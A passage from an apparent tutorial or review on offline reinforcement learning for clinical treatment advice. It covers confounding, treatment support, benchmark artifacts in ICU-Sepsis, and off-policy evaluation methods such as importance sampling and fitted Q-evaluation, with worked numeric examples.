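| Mild cases | 320 of 400 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
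| Severe cases | 40 of 100 (40%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| All patients | 360 of 500 (72%) | 265 of 500 (53%) |

The high dose is five points better for both mild and severe cases. But the record contains only the bottom row, where the low dose appears 19 points better because most of the patients who took it had mild cases.

Of the 625 successes, 360 followed the low dose, so a model conditioned on success gives the low dose a probability of 58% and the high dose 42%. The doctors' success rate was 62.5%. Drawing doses from the model's probabilities would achieve 62.1%. Always choosing the more probable dose would give everyone the low dose and achieve 60%, whereas giving everyone the high dose would achieve 65%.

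Russo's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires the state to contain everything relevant. Dividing by the probabilities from a behaviour-cloning model doesn't help either. Doctors gave each dose to half the patients, so the ratios are 1.15 for the low dose and 0.85 for the high dose, which still favours the low dose. A value-based method would compare 72% with 53% and reach the same wrong answer. More patients of the same kind would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around that answer.

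If the record did show severity, the model could compare doses within each group. Conditioning on success would raise the share of mild patients on the high dose from 20% to 21%, and the share of severe patients from 80% to 82%. Both changes are small but in the right direction. An imperfect severity score would help less. If it sorted 80% of patients correctly, and its errors were unrelated to the dose or the result, the low dose would still appear about 13 points better among patients with the same score.

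*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the goal prompt itself is part of the problem. In Example 4, 405 of the 625 successes were mild cases, so a model given the goal "success" recommends doses as if the patient had a 65% chance of being a mild case. The true chance is still 50%, because a doctor learns nothing about how ill the patient is by typing in a goal.

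Ortega and colleagues illustrate a related error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not given the prize's location, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the model chooses a box itself, it predicts success with certainty, although its chance of success is 50%.

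The same error can affect later visits. In the records of Example 4, 80% of patients on the low dose were mild cases. If a patient takes the low dose because the model recommended it, the model treats that dose at the next visit as evidence of a mild illness, as if a doctor had chosen it, and may recommend it again. Ortega and colleagues show that a model should learn from the results of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. To apply this correction, the designer must know how the hidden factor, the treatment and the result are related. A hospital would also need to record which prescriptions followed the model's advice, because a doctor's decision to override it might still contain information about the patient.

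In a simulation, researchers know the true outcomes, so they can directly measure the damage caused by variables missing from the records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag built a sepsis simulator and hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. Evaluation from the records overestimated how well the learned policy would do, and the policy performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

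### A gain that disappeared in a stroke registry

Researchers have no simulator against which to check results from real patients, but they can test whether an apparent gain depends on how ill the patients were at the start. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) did this with a Korean stroke registry. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a guideline change in April 2018. Each model recommended one of six options for preventing another stroke, once soon after admission and again at discharge. The options ranged from no drug to two clot-preventing drugs together, and two of them paired a clot-preventing drug with a statin. The main outcome was disability at three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

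Using one reward and an earlier, larger group of patients, Rhee first compared five families of algorithms: conservative Q-learning, two other value-based methods, a decision transformer and behaviour cloning. None showed a gain over the doctors. The main evaluation method, fitted Q-evaluation, was unavailable for the decision transformer, whose own value estimate was the same as the doctors'. All the later results come from conservative Q-learning, so the study doesn't show a decision transformer first outperforming the doctors and then losing that advantage.

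With a common type of reward based on disability, conservative Q-learning appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Even at face value, this is a small gain of about 0.06 points on the disability scale, where one point corresponds to 0.167.

Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts about the patient that excluded treatment. The model accounted for 70% of the variation between patients. Rhee subtracted this prediction from the actual result to reward doing better than expected, and adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. With both adjustments, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

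| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Same, with only disability adjusted | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Same, with both parts adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| One-year disability | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| One-year disability, adjusted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

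A prediction made from a patient's starting condition is the same whichever drug the patient takes. If learning and evaluation were exact, subtracting it from the reward would therefore not change which drug is best or the difference between two policies. A gain that disappears after this adjustment is probably due, at least in part, to a failure to separate the effect of the drugs from the patients' prognosis.

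The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because the adjusted reward also omits an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The one-year reward had neither term, and its gain also disappeared, so the one-year result is more convincing. The negative result in the third row shows how sensitive the estimate was to how the reward was defined.

Before making these adjustments, Rhee had checked the gain with a common measure called an *E-value*, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain the whole effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a commentary on a model for timing the drug vasopressin in septic shock, uses 1.46 as an example, meaning that a factor that made both the treatment and the outcome 46% more likely could explain the effect. Rhee's E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would usually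 suggest a very robust result.

The check missed the problem because an E-value concerns factors that are absent from the record. Severity was recorded and strongly affected the outcome used as the reward, but the evaluation failed to separate its effect from that of treatment. This error would remain even if there were no hidden factors.

The E-value of 18.37 is also doubtful. An E-value is normally calculated from a risk ratio, but Rhee calculated it from the difference between two policies, using a non-standard formula that divides the gain by its standard error. A tiny gain therefore receives a large E-value if the estimate is precise. Different assumptions about the standard error gave E-values of 18, 36 and 302 for the same gain.

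The study has other limits. It covers one registry of large Korean hospitals that followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. About 98% of the recorded features hardly changed between the two decisions, so the study barely tested sequential treatment. About 4,900 patients had no recorded three-month outcome, and their strokes were more severe on arrival than those of the patients analyzed. Rhee, the only author, works for JLK, a medical AI company.

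The adjustment may also remove some real benefit, because the predicted outcome partly reflects the drugs that such patients usually received. Rhee estimates that it could remove up to 27% of a true effect. Correcting for a loss that large would raise the estimate in which only three-month disability is adjusted from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 0.03 points on the disability scale. The study can't rule out a real gain of that size.

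### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors order tests for a reason, so a missing result can be informative. In Example 4, a doctor who recognised a severe case might have ordered an extra blood test. Even if the record doesn't include severity, the presence of that test is a clue to it. The diabetes model's codes for missing tests preserve such clues, but their meaning depends on which patients the hospital usually tests. If the hospital later starts giving everyone the test, its presence no longer indicates a severe case.

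Missing outcomes cause a different problem, because a visit without an HbA1c reading cannot supply a goal. In an earlier example, a drug looked better only because doctors tested its patients more often, which gave them more chances of a low reading. A similar bias can arise even when each patient has only one later visit. Suppose doctors prescribe drugs A and B equally often, and half of the patients on each reach the target. Doctors test everyone on drug B because it can cause low blood sugar, but only half of the patients on drug A, chosen without regard to the result. The record then contains twice as many successes on drug B, so a model given the target as its goal recommends drug B 67% of the time.

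A value-based method that ignored the untested patients would avoid this error, because half of the tested patients succeeded on each drug. But its estimates would be wrong if testing depended on how well the treatment worked. For instance, patients who feel worse may skip their appointments. If half of the patients for whom drug A failed skipped theirs and everyone else attended, the recorded success rate on drug A would rise from 50% to 67%. Lee and colleagues removed data without HbA1c readings before training the evaluator model that predicts the effect of their recommendations, which left 4,091 sequences from the original 4,788 patients. This step is safe only if the remaining patients respond to treatment in the same way as those without readings.

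*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) shows how to correct for outcomes that are missing because of their own value. The method learns how the patient's next state relates to the result in cases where the result is known, then uses that relationship to fill in missing results. In diabetes, it could use the glucose reading, which nearly every visit has, to fill in a missing HbA1c.

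The correction itself assumes that the next state is detailed enough to distinguish between different results and that every result has some chance of being recorded. It also assumes that, once the true result is known, the clue is unrelated to whether anyone recorded it. A doctor who orders an HbA1c test because the patient's glucose is high would violate this last assumption.

### Allowing for hidden confounding

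Methods for dealing with unrecorded causes replace the assumption that there are none with a weaker one.

*Sensitivity analysis* assumes a limit on how strong the hidden factor is and calculates the worst result within that limit. The researcher can raise the limit until the conclusion no longer holds. In Example 4, the apparent success rate was 1.36 times as high on the low dose as on the high dose, which gives an E-value of 2.1. Mild cases were four times as common among patients on the low dose, and up to twice as likely to succeed on a given dose. Together, these differences could produce an apparent ratio of up to 1.6 even if the doses worked equally well, so severity is strong enough to explain the observed 1.36. In practice, the researcher doesn't know how strong the hidden factor is and has to judge what is plausible.

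This becomes much harder over a long course of treatment. If unrecorded information makes each of a doctor's choices 10% more likely than the record suggests, a given series of 20 choices becomes 6.7 times as likely. Namkoong and colleagues show that bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Their method gives useful limits when hidden factors affect only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics on arrival, and later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. That assumption is harder to defend for vasopressors, because doctors at the bedside can adjust the dose throughout a patient's stay.

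*Bounds* don't require a limit on the strength of the hidden factor. In Example 4, 360 of the 500 patients on the low dose succeeded. Anywhere from none to all of the other 500 could have succeeded on the low dose, so if everyone had taken it, the success rate would have been between 36% and 86%. For the high dose, the range is 26.5% to 76.5%. Both ranges contain the true values of 60% and 65%, but they overlap too much to show which dose is better.

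*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Alvarez and Ferrando, 2026) extends this approach to a series of visits. The method works backwards from the last visit and calculates the best and worst average results consistent with the records at each step. An invented example has a million HIV patients and two treatment decisions, with hidden confounding allowed only at the first. The usual analysis estimates that treating everyone at both visits would give an average of 150.1 CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, per cubic millimetre. The bounds are 140.1 and 156.4. The bounds for never treating anyone are 93.7 and 109.8. The two ranges don't overlap, so in this example the conclusion that treatment helps holds despite the hidden confounding.

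The method requires the hidden factor to be temporary. It may affect the treatment and the result at one visit, but it can affect later visits only through the recorded state. Alvarez and Ferrando say that a brief flare of symptoms qualifies but chronic frailty doesn't. They also treat the frequencies in the records as exact, so the ranges from a real dataset would have to be wider.

An *instrument* is something that influences which treatment patients receive and affects the outcome only through that treatment. Suppose two hospitals treat the same mix of patients as in Example 4, but one gives the high dose to 70% of them and the other to 30%, purely from habit. Their success rates would be 63.5% and 61.5%. Dividing the two-point difference in success by the 40-point difference in treatment gives the correct benefit of five points, even if nobody recorded severity. However, a study would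 need about 9,000 patients at each hospital to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. Other small differences between the hospitals can also distort the estimate badly. If better nursing added another two points at the first hospital, the estimated benefit of the high dose would double to ten points.

Rhee tried this with 6,458 stroke patients who had an irregular heartbeat, using each hospital's rate of prescribing anticoagulants as the instrument. The rate strongly predicted which patients received the drugs. But 10 of 28 checks showed significant differences linked to the rate, which suggests that the hospitals differed in other ways that could affect recovery. The estimated effect was 0.279, with a 95% interval from −1.06 to +1.21, and Rhee concluded that the estimate had no causal interpretation.

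## What happens when the model recommends something clinicians rarely did?

Earlier, support meant only that clinicians had some chance of giving a treatment to similar patients. That would be enough if records were unlimited, but a treatment that only three similar patients received is hardly better understood than one that nobody received. A practical definition therefore needs a minimum number of cases.

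### Support at one step and over a whole course

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) describes a widely used benchmark, a simulated sepsis patient on which researchers compare algorithms. The benchmark sorts the records of about 17,000 patients into groups with similar measurements and treats each group as a state. It counts a pair of fluid and vasopressor doses as supported in a state if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports that the current version has 713 states and 25 dose pairs, or 17,825 combinations, of which only 2,238 are supported, about three per state.

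The data become even sparser when drugs are combined. Of 4,096 possible combinations, 441 occurred in the diabetes data, and the sliced records contain roughly 46,000 prescriptions for them, an average of about 105 per combination. But the model has to learn how each combination relates to each of 140 HbA1c goals. That makes 61,740 pairs, which is more than the number of prescriptions even before accounting for differences between patients.

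A whole course of treatment has support only if enough patients received every step of it. The probability that doctors would have given the course is the product of their probabilities at each step:

β(a₁ | h₁) × β(a₂ | h₂) × … × β(a_T | h_T)

where h is the patient's history at that step. Even if doctors give the recommended dose 70% of the time, only 0.08% of patients would receive it at all of 20 four-hour steps. In the *ICU-Sepsis* benchmark, the clinicians' own policy chooses a dose pair without support in 12% of decisions, but 48% of courses contain at least one such choice.

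According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, all-policy coverage means that the records cover every state and action that any policy could reach, which is hard to satisfy. Single-policy coverage requires this for only one policy. A hospital therefore needs records of the treatments the recommended policy would choose, including in the states that policy would lead patients to, but not of every conceivable treatment.

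### How value-based methods go wrong, and two remedies

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how badly a value-based method can perform when its data leaves out some actions. They trained one program to control a simulated hopping robot and gave everything it recorded to a second program, which used the same algorithm but never controlled the robot. The second program performed much worse in every trial. When they trained a program this way on an expert's data, it soon chose actions the expert hadn't taken, because it wrongly estimated that they were better. A program that controls the robot can correct such errors by trying the actions, which a program trained only on recorded data can't do.

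Their remedy, Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits the choice of actions before comparing their values. One network learns to propose actions like those recorded in similar states, another may adjust them slightly, and BCQ picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a simple version does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded state, provided that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of patients. The restriction also doesn't ensure improvement in practice. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from one policy, the existing methods designed for fixed datasets failed to beat it.

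Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimated values of those the data don't support. Its training loss is

ordinary Q-learning error + α × (average value of the actions the policy prefers − average value of the recorded actions)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy prefers a drug that doctors often gave, the two averages largely cancel. If it prefers a drug they rarely gave, training pushes that drug's value down, and there are few recorded results to hold it up. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the policy's estimated value is then a lower bound on its true value. This applies to the policy's average, and the value of an individual treatment that doctors commonly gave may still be too high.

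*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the size of the underestimate, without approximation error, as the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the recorded one, which also appears in Russo's theorem. For a policy that always gives one drug, the divergence is 1/β − 1, where β is the share of patients to whom doctors gave it. This is 1 for a drug given to half the patients and 19 for a drug given to 5%. The divergence depends on this share, not on the number of patients, so it is the same for a drug with 5,000 recorded results among 100,000 patients as for one with five among 100.

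### Why goal conditioning is only partly protected

Goal conditioning can multiply the probability that doctors would give a treatment by at most 1 / P(g | s), where P(g | s) is the probability that a patient in state s reaches goal g. A rare treatment therefore stays unlikely when the goal is common, but it can become the top recommendation when the goal is rare. Suppose that only two of 200 similar patients reached an HbA1c below 5.7%, and that both took a drug combination that none of the others took. The limit is now 100, and an exact model given that goal raises the combination's probability from 1% to 100%, based on two people who may simply have been lucky. Checking how often doctors gave each treatment might catch this case. It wouldn't catch a combination that 40 patients took if only two of them reached the goal, although the model would still have only two successes to learn from.

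Brandfonbrener and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error caused by having a finite number of patient histories. The limit is proportional to 1/α, where α here means the smallest share of patients in any state who reach the goal, and it shrinks with the fourth root of the number of histories. If 1% of patients reach the goal instead of 10%, the limit is ten times larger, and bringing it back down would take 10,000 times as many histories. They construct a task in which the number of histories needed grows as 10^(H/2) for H steps, or about ten billion for 20 steps, even though every action has a fixed result. These are worst cases, and a network that generalises well from common goals to rare ones could need far fewer histories.

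The network's design also affects how it responds to targets outside its training data. When *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* requested returns above any in a low-quality set of simulated walking data, a small return-conditioned network performed much worse, while a decision transformer kept working. The paper proposes that attention lets the transformer ignore an unfamiliar target. The researchers tested this by merging the target with the state so that the transformer couldn't ignore one without the other, and its performance then fell too. In a clinic, ignoring an impossible goal would be safer than guessing, as long as the doctor knew the model had ignored it.

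The diabetes model's fixed list of 441 combinations doesn't solve the problem either. Each combination appears in the records, but the model can recommend it to any patient, even if clinicians gave it only to patients with failing kidneys.

### What a benchmark invents

A patient simulator must produce an outcome for every possible treatment. In *ICU-Sepsis*, that includes 15,587 combinations of state and dose pair that appear too rarely in the records to count as supported. By default, the benchmark treats an unsupported dose pair as if the doctor had picked at random from the state's supported pairs, which Alif and colleagues call the mean rule. The software also offers a terminate rule, under which the patient dies immediately. Choudhary and colleagues reject that option because it adds artificial deaths, and because an algorithm could then appear to improve just by learning to avoid those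 doses.

The choice of rule can determine how good a policy looks. Under the mean rule, a policy that picks doses at random has a survival rate of 0.780, almost the same as the 0.782 for the clinicians' policy, because most of the random choices are turned into choices among doses that doctors often gave. Under the terminate rule, the random policy has a survival rate of 0.008, compared with 0.416 for the clinicians' policy.

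Neither figure has to be the true one. In the original records, 77% of patients survived, so 0.416 clearly doesn't describe how the doctors did. Alif and colleagues instead use the rules as the two ends of a range:

- **Lower bound.** Death is the worst outcome in the benchmark. Replacing every unknown result with death can therefore only lower a policy's value, and this end of the range needs no assumption about the rare treatments.
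- **Upper bound with an assumption.** The mean rule gives the highest possible value if rare treatments have *no hidden benefit*. This means that giving a rare treatment once, and then continuing with the policy, is on average no better than giving one of the supported treatments at random.
- **Upper bound without the assumption.** The extreme alternative is that every patient who receives a rare treatment survives. The highest possible value is then the lower bound plus p, the probability that a course includes at least one rare treatment. For the clinicians this is 0.416 + 0.476, or 0.892.

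One policy is certified to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The table shows the ranges for some of the policies Alif and colleagues evaluated. "Restricted" means the policy could choose only supported dose pairs.

| Policy | Courses with a rare treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best restricted policy | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
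| BCQ, restricted | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Conservative Q-learning, unrestricted | 3.6% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random choice | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

If there is no hidden benefit, the best restricted policy is certified to beat the clinicians, because 0.875 is above 0.782. Without that assumption, the clinicians' value could be as high as 0.892, and no policy is certified to beat either the clinicians or random choice. The table also shows that BCQ doesn't guarantee support by this standard, since without the restriction it chose a rarely logged dose in about one course in eight.

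Alif and colleagues then compared 50 policies, produced by 20 methods, on each of 50 simulated datasets. They could certify 72.9% of all pairs, but in nearly all of these, both policies never leave the supported treatments. Among pairs where at least one policy leaves them, they could certify 6.6% without the assumption and 46.3% with it.

A small hidden benefit could overturn many of the comparisons that depend on the assumption. Alif and colleagues credited the losing policy with a fraction of the largest hidden benefit that the benchmark permits. When that fraction was one tenth, the share of certified pairs fell from 46.3% to 24.9%. For unrestricted BCQ, one tenth corresponds to only 0.4 percentage points of survival. The comparison between the best restricted policy and the clinicians is much harder to overturn, because by the formula that would take about 85% of the largest possible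 benefit.

The assumption is reasonable if doctors avoided a treatment because it usually does harm. But a hospital might want a learned model because doctors may have overlooked a better treatment, and the assumption rules that out. The 6.6% figure is therefore more relevant for anyone hoping to find new treatments in old records.

### Testing the bounds on simulators

Real records can't show whether a certified comparison is correct, so Alif and colleagues repeated the construction on simulators. One was Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, in which every treatment's true effect is known. When they used the true effects of the supported treatments, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. The theorem guaranteed most of these results, so the informative ones are the 41,907 that depended on the assumption of no hidden benefit.

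They also generated artificial decision problems and gave some of them a hidden benefit. In these problems, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that depended on the assumption were wrong. The fragility measure helped identify the wrong ones. Of the comparisons that could tolerate more than half of the largest possible benefit, only 3% were wrong.

Alif and colleagues found a more practical failure when they estimated the effects of the supported treatments from a limited number of simulated patients, as any real benchmark must. About 10.6% of the certified comparisons were wrong in the sepsis simulator, and 9.2% in the artificial problems. Most of the sepsis errors involved two policies that used only supported treatments, so the invented results didn't cause those errors. Twenty-one patients are enough to pass the threshold, which is too few to measure a survival rate accurately.

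Allowing for this uncertainty sharply reduces the number of certified results. Resampling the simulated patients cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven settings, but it also cut the share of certified pairs from 80% to 50%. With strict 95% confidence limits on the treatment effects, which covered at least 94% of the range of possible values, no pairs were certified.

The certified comparisons were wrong most often when the records omitted a cause of the outcome. When Alif and colleagues removed diabetes from the simulated patients' records but let the simulated doctor still see it, 43.7% of the certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when the records were complete. The bounds account for treatments that doctors rarely gave, but they assume that the recorded effects of all the others are accurate.

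### How far to depart from practice

Lowering the minimum number of cases required for a treatment gives a model more treatments to choose from and makes its predicted results look better. When a treatment must appear in more than 20 cases, the best possible policy in *ICU-Sepsis* has a survival rate of 0.88. When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the threshold to 5, the value used in the original AI Clinician study, the rate rose to 0.96. They suspect that the policy was exploiting rare treatments that had happened to go well.

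A treatment that clinicians rarely gave can have a perfect survival record by chance. If its true survival rate is 77%, the chance that every patient survives is 21% in a group of six and 0.4% in a group of 21. A search through thousands of combinations of state and treatment will therefore find many perfect records based on six patients and very few based on 21.

Staying with common treatments can also rule out better ones. Alif and colleagues simulated a doctor who withholds antibiotics. In one set of the resulting records, the best treatment had support in only 17% of states. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for discharge, the doctor scored −0.23, the best policy limited to supported treatments scored −0.07, and the best policy overall scored 0.44. Learning more carefully from the same records couldn't have closed the gap between the two policies, because the records rarely included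 the treatment patients needed.

The usual benchmark does not penalize a method for avoiding rare treatments, even if some patients would do better with them. Alif and colleagues prove that under either the mean rule or the terminate rule, some policy limited to supported treatments scores at least as well as every other policy.

Safety and improvement conflict less when researchers measure support by the number of cases rather than by how closely a policy resembles usual practice. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws a similar distinction between density constraints, which depend on how often the recorded policy chose each action and can be too restrictive, and support constraints, which only require that the action be among those it chose. If 30% of doctors prefer a particular second diabetes drug, always recommending it is a large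 change from average practice, but the records may contain thousands of patients who took it. Such differences between doctors are the most promising place to look for verifiable improvements. The advantage fades over long courses of treatment, because few patients will have received the less common option at every step.

### When to withhold advice

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applies a count directly to treatment. ECMO is a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Each hour, the system chooses whether to raise, lower or keep each of four settings, such as blood flow. The data cover only 78 children, for an average of 80 hours each.

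One method groups similar hours of patient care and counts how often clinicians made each change within the group. Suppose a group contains 200 hours in which clinicians left the oxygen flow alone 140 times, raised it 54 times and lowered it six times. If the method requires at least ten cases, lowering the flow has too few, so the policy keeps the clinicians' 3% probability for that choice. It moves the other 97% to whichever of the other two choices has the higher estimated value. If no choice has enough cases, the policy follows the clinicians' usual practice. With a minimum of five, lowering the flow would qualify, and chance good outcomes in just six hours could make it the preferred choice.

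The constrained policy's recommendations differed from clinicians' choices 71% less often than those of an ordinary value-based method, and its estimated value was higher than that of a policy trained to imitate clinicians. It also scored 38% better than the ordinary method on a measure combining estimated value with agreement, but a method designed to stay close to clinicians was likely to do well on that measure.

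The count is in hours, so ten hours from one child could meet the minimum of ten, although they provide little evidence about other children. It also treats the four settings separately, even though three choices for each make 81 combinations. The policy could therefore recommend four changes that are each common but that no clinician ever made together.

Other systems measure distance instead of counting. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a guard to conservative Q-learning that flags a state and treatment if they lie too far from the centre of the data. This takes little computation, but there may be no data near the centre. If half the doctors give 10 units of a drug and half give 50, a dose of 30 is at the centre even though nobody gave it.

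All these checks can miss the reason a treatment was rare.

**Example 5.** The records of 400 patients look the same, but 300 of the patients have a heart problem that makes drug B dangerous, which their doctors noticed but didn't record. Doctors gave drug B to 40 of the other 100 patients, and it worked for 32 of them (80%). They gave drug A to the remaining 360 patients, and it worked for 60% of them.

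Drug B easily meets a 20-case minimum and appears to succeed 80% of the time, so a value-based system with a support check would recommend it to all 400 patients. Yet for three-quarters of them, no truly similar patient took drug B. A goal-conditioned model that takes its top choice would stay with drug A, giving drug B a probability of only 13%. This protects the patients with the heart problem, but only because clinicians prescribed drug A more often, and the model would give the same advice if drug B were safe for everyone.

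Recording more about each patient would reveal the heart problem, but it would also leave fewer similar patients to count. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into as many as 1,024 groups, which would average fewer than five of the Korean diabetes patients each. Broader groups would include more patients, but they might combine people whom doctors had good reason to treat differently.

Withholding advice also affects some patients more than others. Choudhary and colleagues removed every state in which no dose pair had enough cases, and a bedside system with the same rule would give no advice for patients in those states. These patients are likely to include people with unusual illnesses, whose doctors may most want help. A new drug would also be excluded until enough doctors had prescribed it without the system's advice.

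A system could at least show how many separate patients with similar records received the recommended treatment, and how closely they resembled the current patient, alongside the patient's overall chance of reaching the goal. If the number is low, it should display that no recommendation is available, because quietly substituting usual practice would look like advice learned from results. Doctors should also be able to record why a treatment is unsuitable, since the number of similar patients treated doesn't capture that reason.

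## How can advice be judged when the recommended treatment was never given?

When a model recommends a treatment the patient didn't receive, researchers have to estimate its outcome from other patients' data or with a second model. This is called off-policy evaluation, and each method can fail without any sign in the final number.

### Agreement with clinicians

The simplest measure avoids estimation by comparing recommendations with what doctors prescribed. Lee and colleagues calculated two rates, drug by drug:

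recall = drugs both recommended and prescribed / all drugs prescribed

false-positive rate = drugs recommended but not prescribed / all drugs not prescribed

Suppose a doctor prescribes metformin and insulin, and the model recommends metformin and empagliflozin from a list of 12 drug groups. Recall is 50%, because the model recommended one of the two groups the doctor prescribed. The false-positive rate is 10%, because it also recommended one of the ten groups the doctor did not prescribe.

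Both rates measure how closely a model matches doctors' prescriptions. A model that copied every prescription would score 100% and 0% even if the patients did badly. A model meant to improve on usual practice has to disagree with it somewhere, but disagreeing worsens both scores even when the model is right, as it would be if it recommended empagliflozin to this patient and that would have helped more than insulin. A low false-positive rate is also easy to achieve, because doctors leave out most of the 12 groups at any visit, and a model that recommended nothing would score 0%. If doctors rarely change a patient's drugs, a model can do well on both rates by repeating the last prescription.

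A related analysis tests whether patients did better when their treatment was closer to the model's advice. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a system that recommends calories, protein and water for patients fed by tube in intensive care. Mortality was lowest where the clinicians' treatment matched the model's advice.

Example 4 shows how this can mislead, because doctors there gave the low dose mostly to mild cases. A model that always recommended the low dose would be wrong for everyone, yet patients whose doctors had agreed with it would have done 19 points better. Tan and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, weight and a severity score, and still found an association between agreement and better outcomes. They found none for a policy that chose at random. The adjustment works only as far as the severity score captures what the doctors saw, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge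 that their analysis can't establish cause.

### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* estimates how patients would fare under a new policy by giving more weight to those whose recorded treatment the policy was likely to choose. A patient's weight is

w = [π(a₁ | h₁) / β(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π(a_T | h_T) / β(a_T | h_T)]

where π is the new policy, β is the behaviour policy and h is the history at each step. With n patients and a total reward of G for each, the two common versions are

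ordinary estimate = Σ w × G / n

weighted estimate = Σ w × G / Σ w

In Example 2, doctors gave drug B to 40% of patients, and it succeeded 70% of the time. For a policy that always gives drug B, each patient on drug A has a weight of 0 and each patient on drug B has a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5. If 40 of 100 patients took drug B and 28 succeeded, both versions give 70%. If 60 patients happened to take it and 42 succeeded, the ordinary version gives 42 × 2.5 / 100, or 105%, which is impossible, while the weighted version still gives 70%. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) uses the weighted version for this reason, although it is slightly biased in small samples.

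Researchers have to estimate β from the records, and small errors multiply across steps. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of ten steps for one patient and correct for the rest, that patient counts almost three times as much as they should. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) estimates β with a behaviour-cloning model and mixes in a 5% chance of choosing a treatment at random. The random share keeps β from coming close to zero, which limits the largest weights.

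The estimate also depends on how the model turns its probabilities into a recommendation. If an exact goal-conditioned model samples treatments from its probabilities, each ratio in the weight is at most 1 / P(g | h), so the weights are fairly even when the goal is common. But always recommending the most probable treatment is a different policy and can do much worse, as in Example 2, so an estimate for one policy could be badly wrong for the other.

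### When almost nobody matches

A policy that always takes its top choice gives every other treatment a probability of zero. A single disagreement with the doctor therefore reduces a patient's weight to zero.

Rahman and colleagues set aside 2,945 patients for testing. Suppose a policy agrees with clinicians at 60% of steps, independently from one step to the next. The share of ten-step histories that match throughout is

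0.6¹⁰ = 0.6%

or about 18 of the 2,945 patients. At the average death rate of 9%, one or two of those 18 would have died. If they all had the same weight, one more death would lower the estimated survival rate by almost six percentage points.

The 18 patients don't all count equally either. The *effective sample size* is (Σ w)² / Σ w², where w is each patient's weight. If 17 of them have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is 37² / 417, or about 3.3 patients. Zhao recommends reporting this number with any estimate, because it can be small even when the test set has thousands of patients.

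A common remedy is to soften the policy, so that it takes its top choice with probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other treatments. Every history then has some weight, but often very little. With 25 dose pairs and an ε of 0.01, one disagreement makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, other things being equal. Raising ε to 0.1 reduces that factor to 216, which makes the evaluation steadier. But the softened policy then follows the original recommendation at all ten steps only 35% of the time, so the evaluation describes a policy that nobody intends to use.

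### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses every patient's record, whether or not it matches the policy throughout. It trains a model to satisfy

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ × Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

where the sum runs over the treatments a′ at the next step. Q-learning, described earlier, uses the highest value at the next step. Fitted Q-evaluation instead uses the average value of what the tested policy would choose there.

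The first round of training predicts only the immediate reward. The second predicts that reward plus the first round's estimate for the next step, and after H rounds the predictions cover H steps. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σ π(a | s₁) Q(s₁, a) over the patients' first states.

The method can combine evidence from different patients, so it doesn't need 18 people who followed the whole course. Its weakness, as with Q-learning, is extrapolation to treatments that few similar patients received. The model also has to be refitted for every policy, so comparing many policies is slow.

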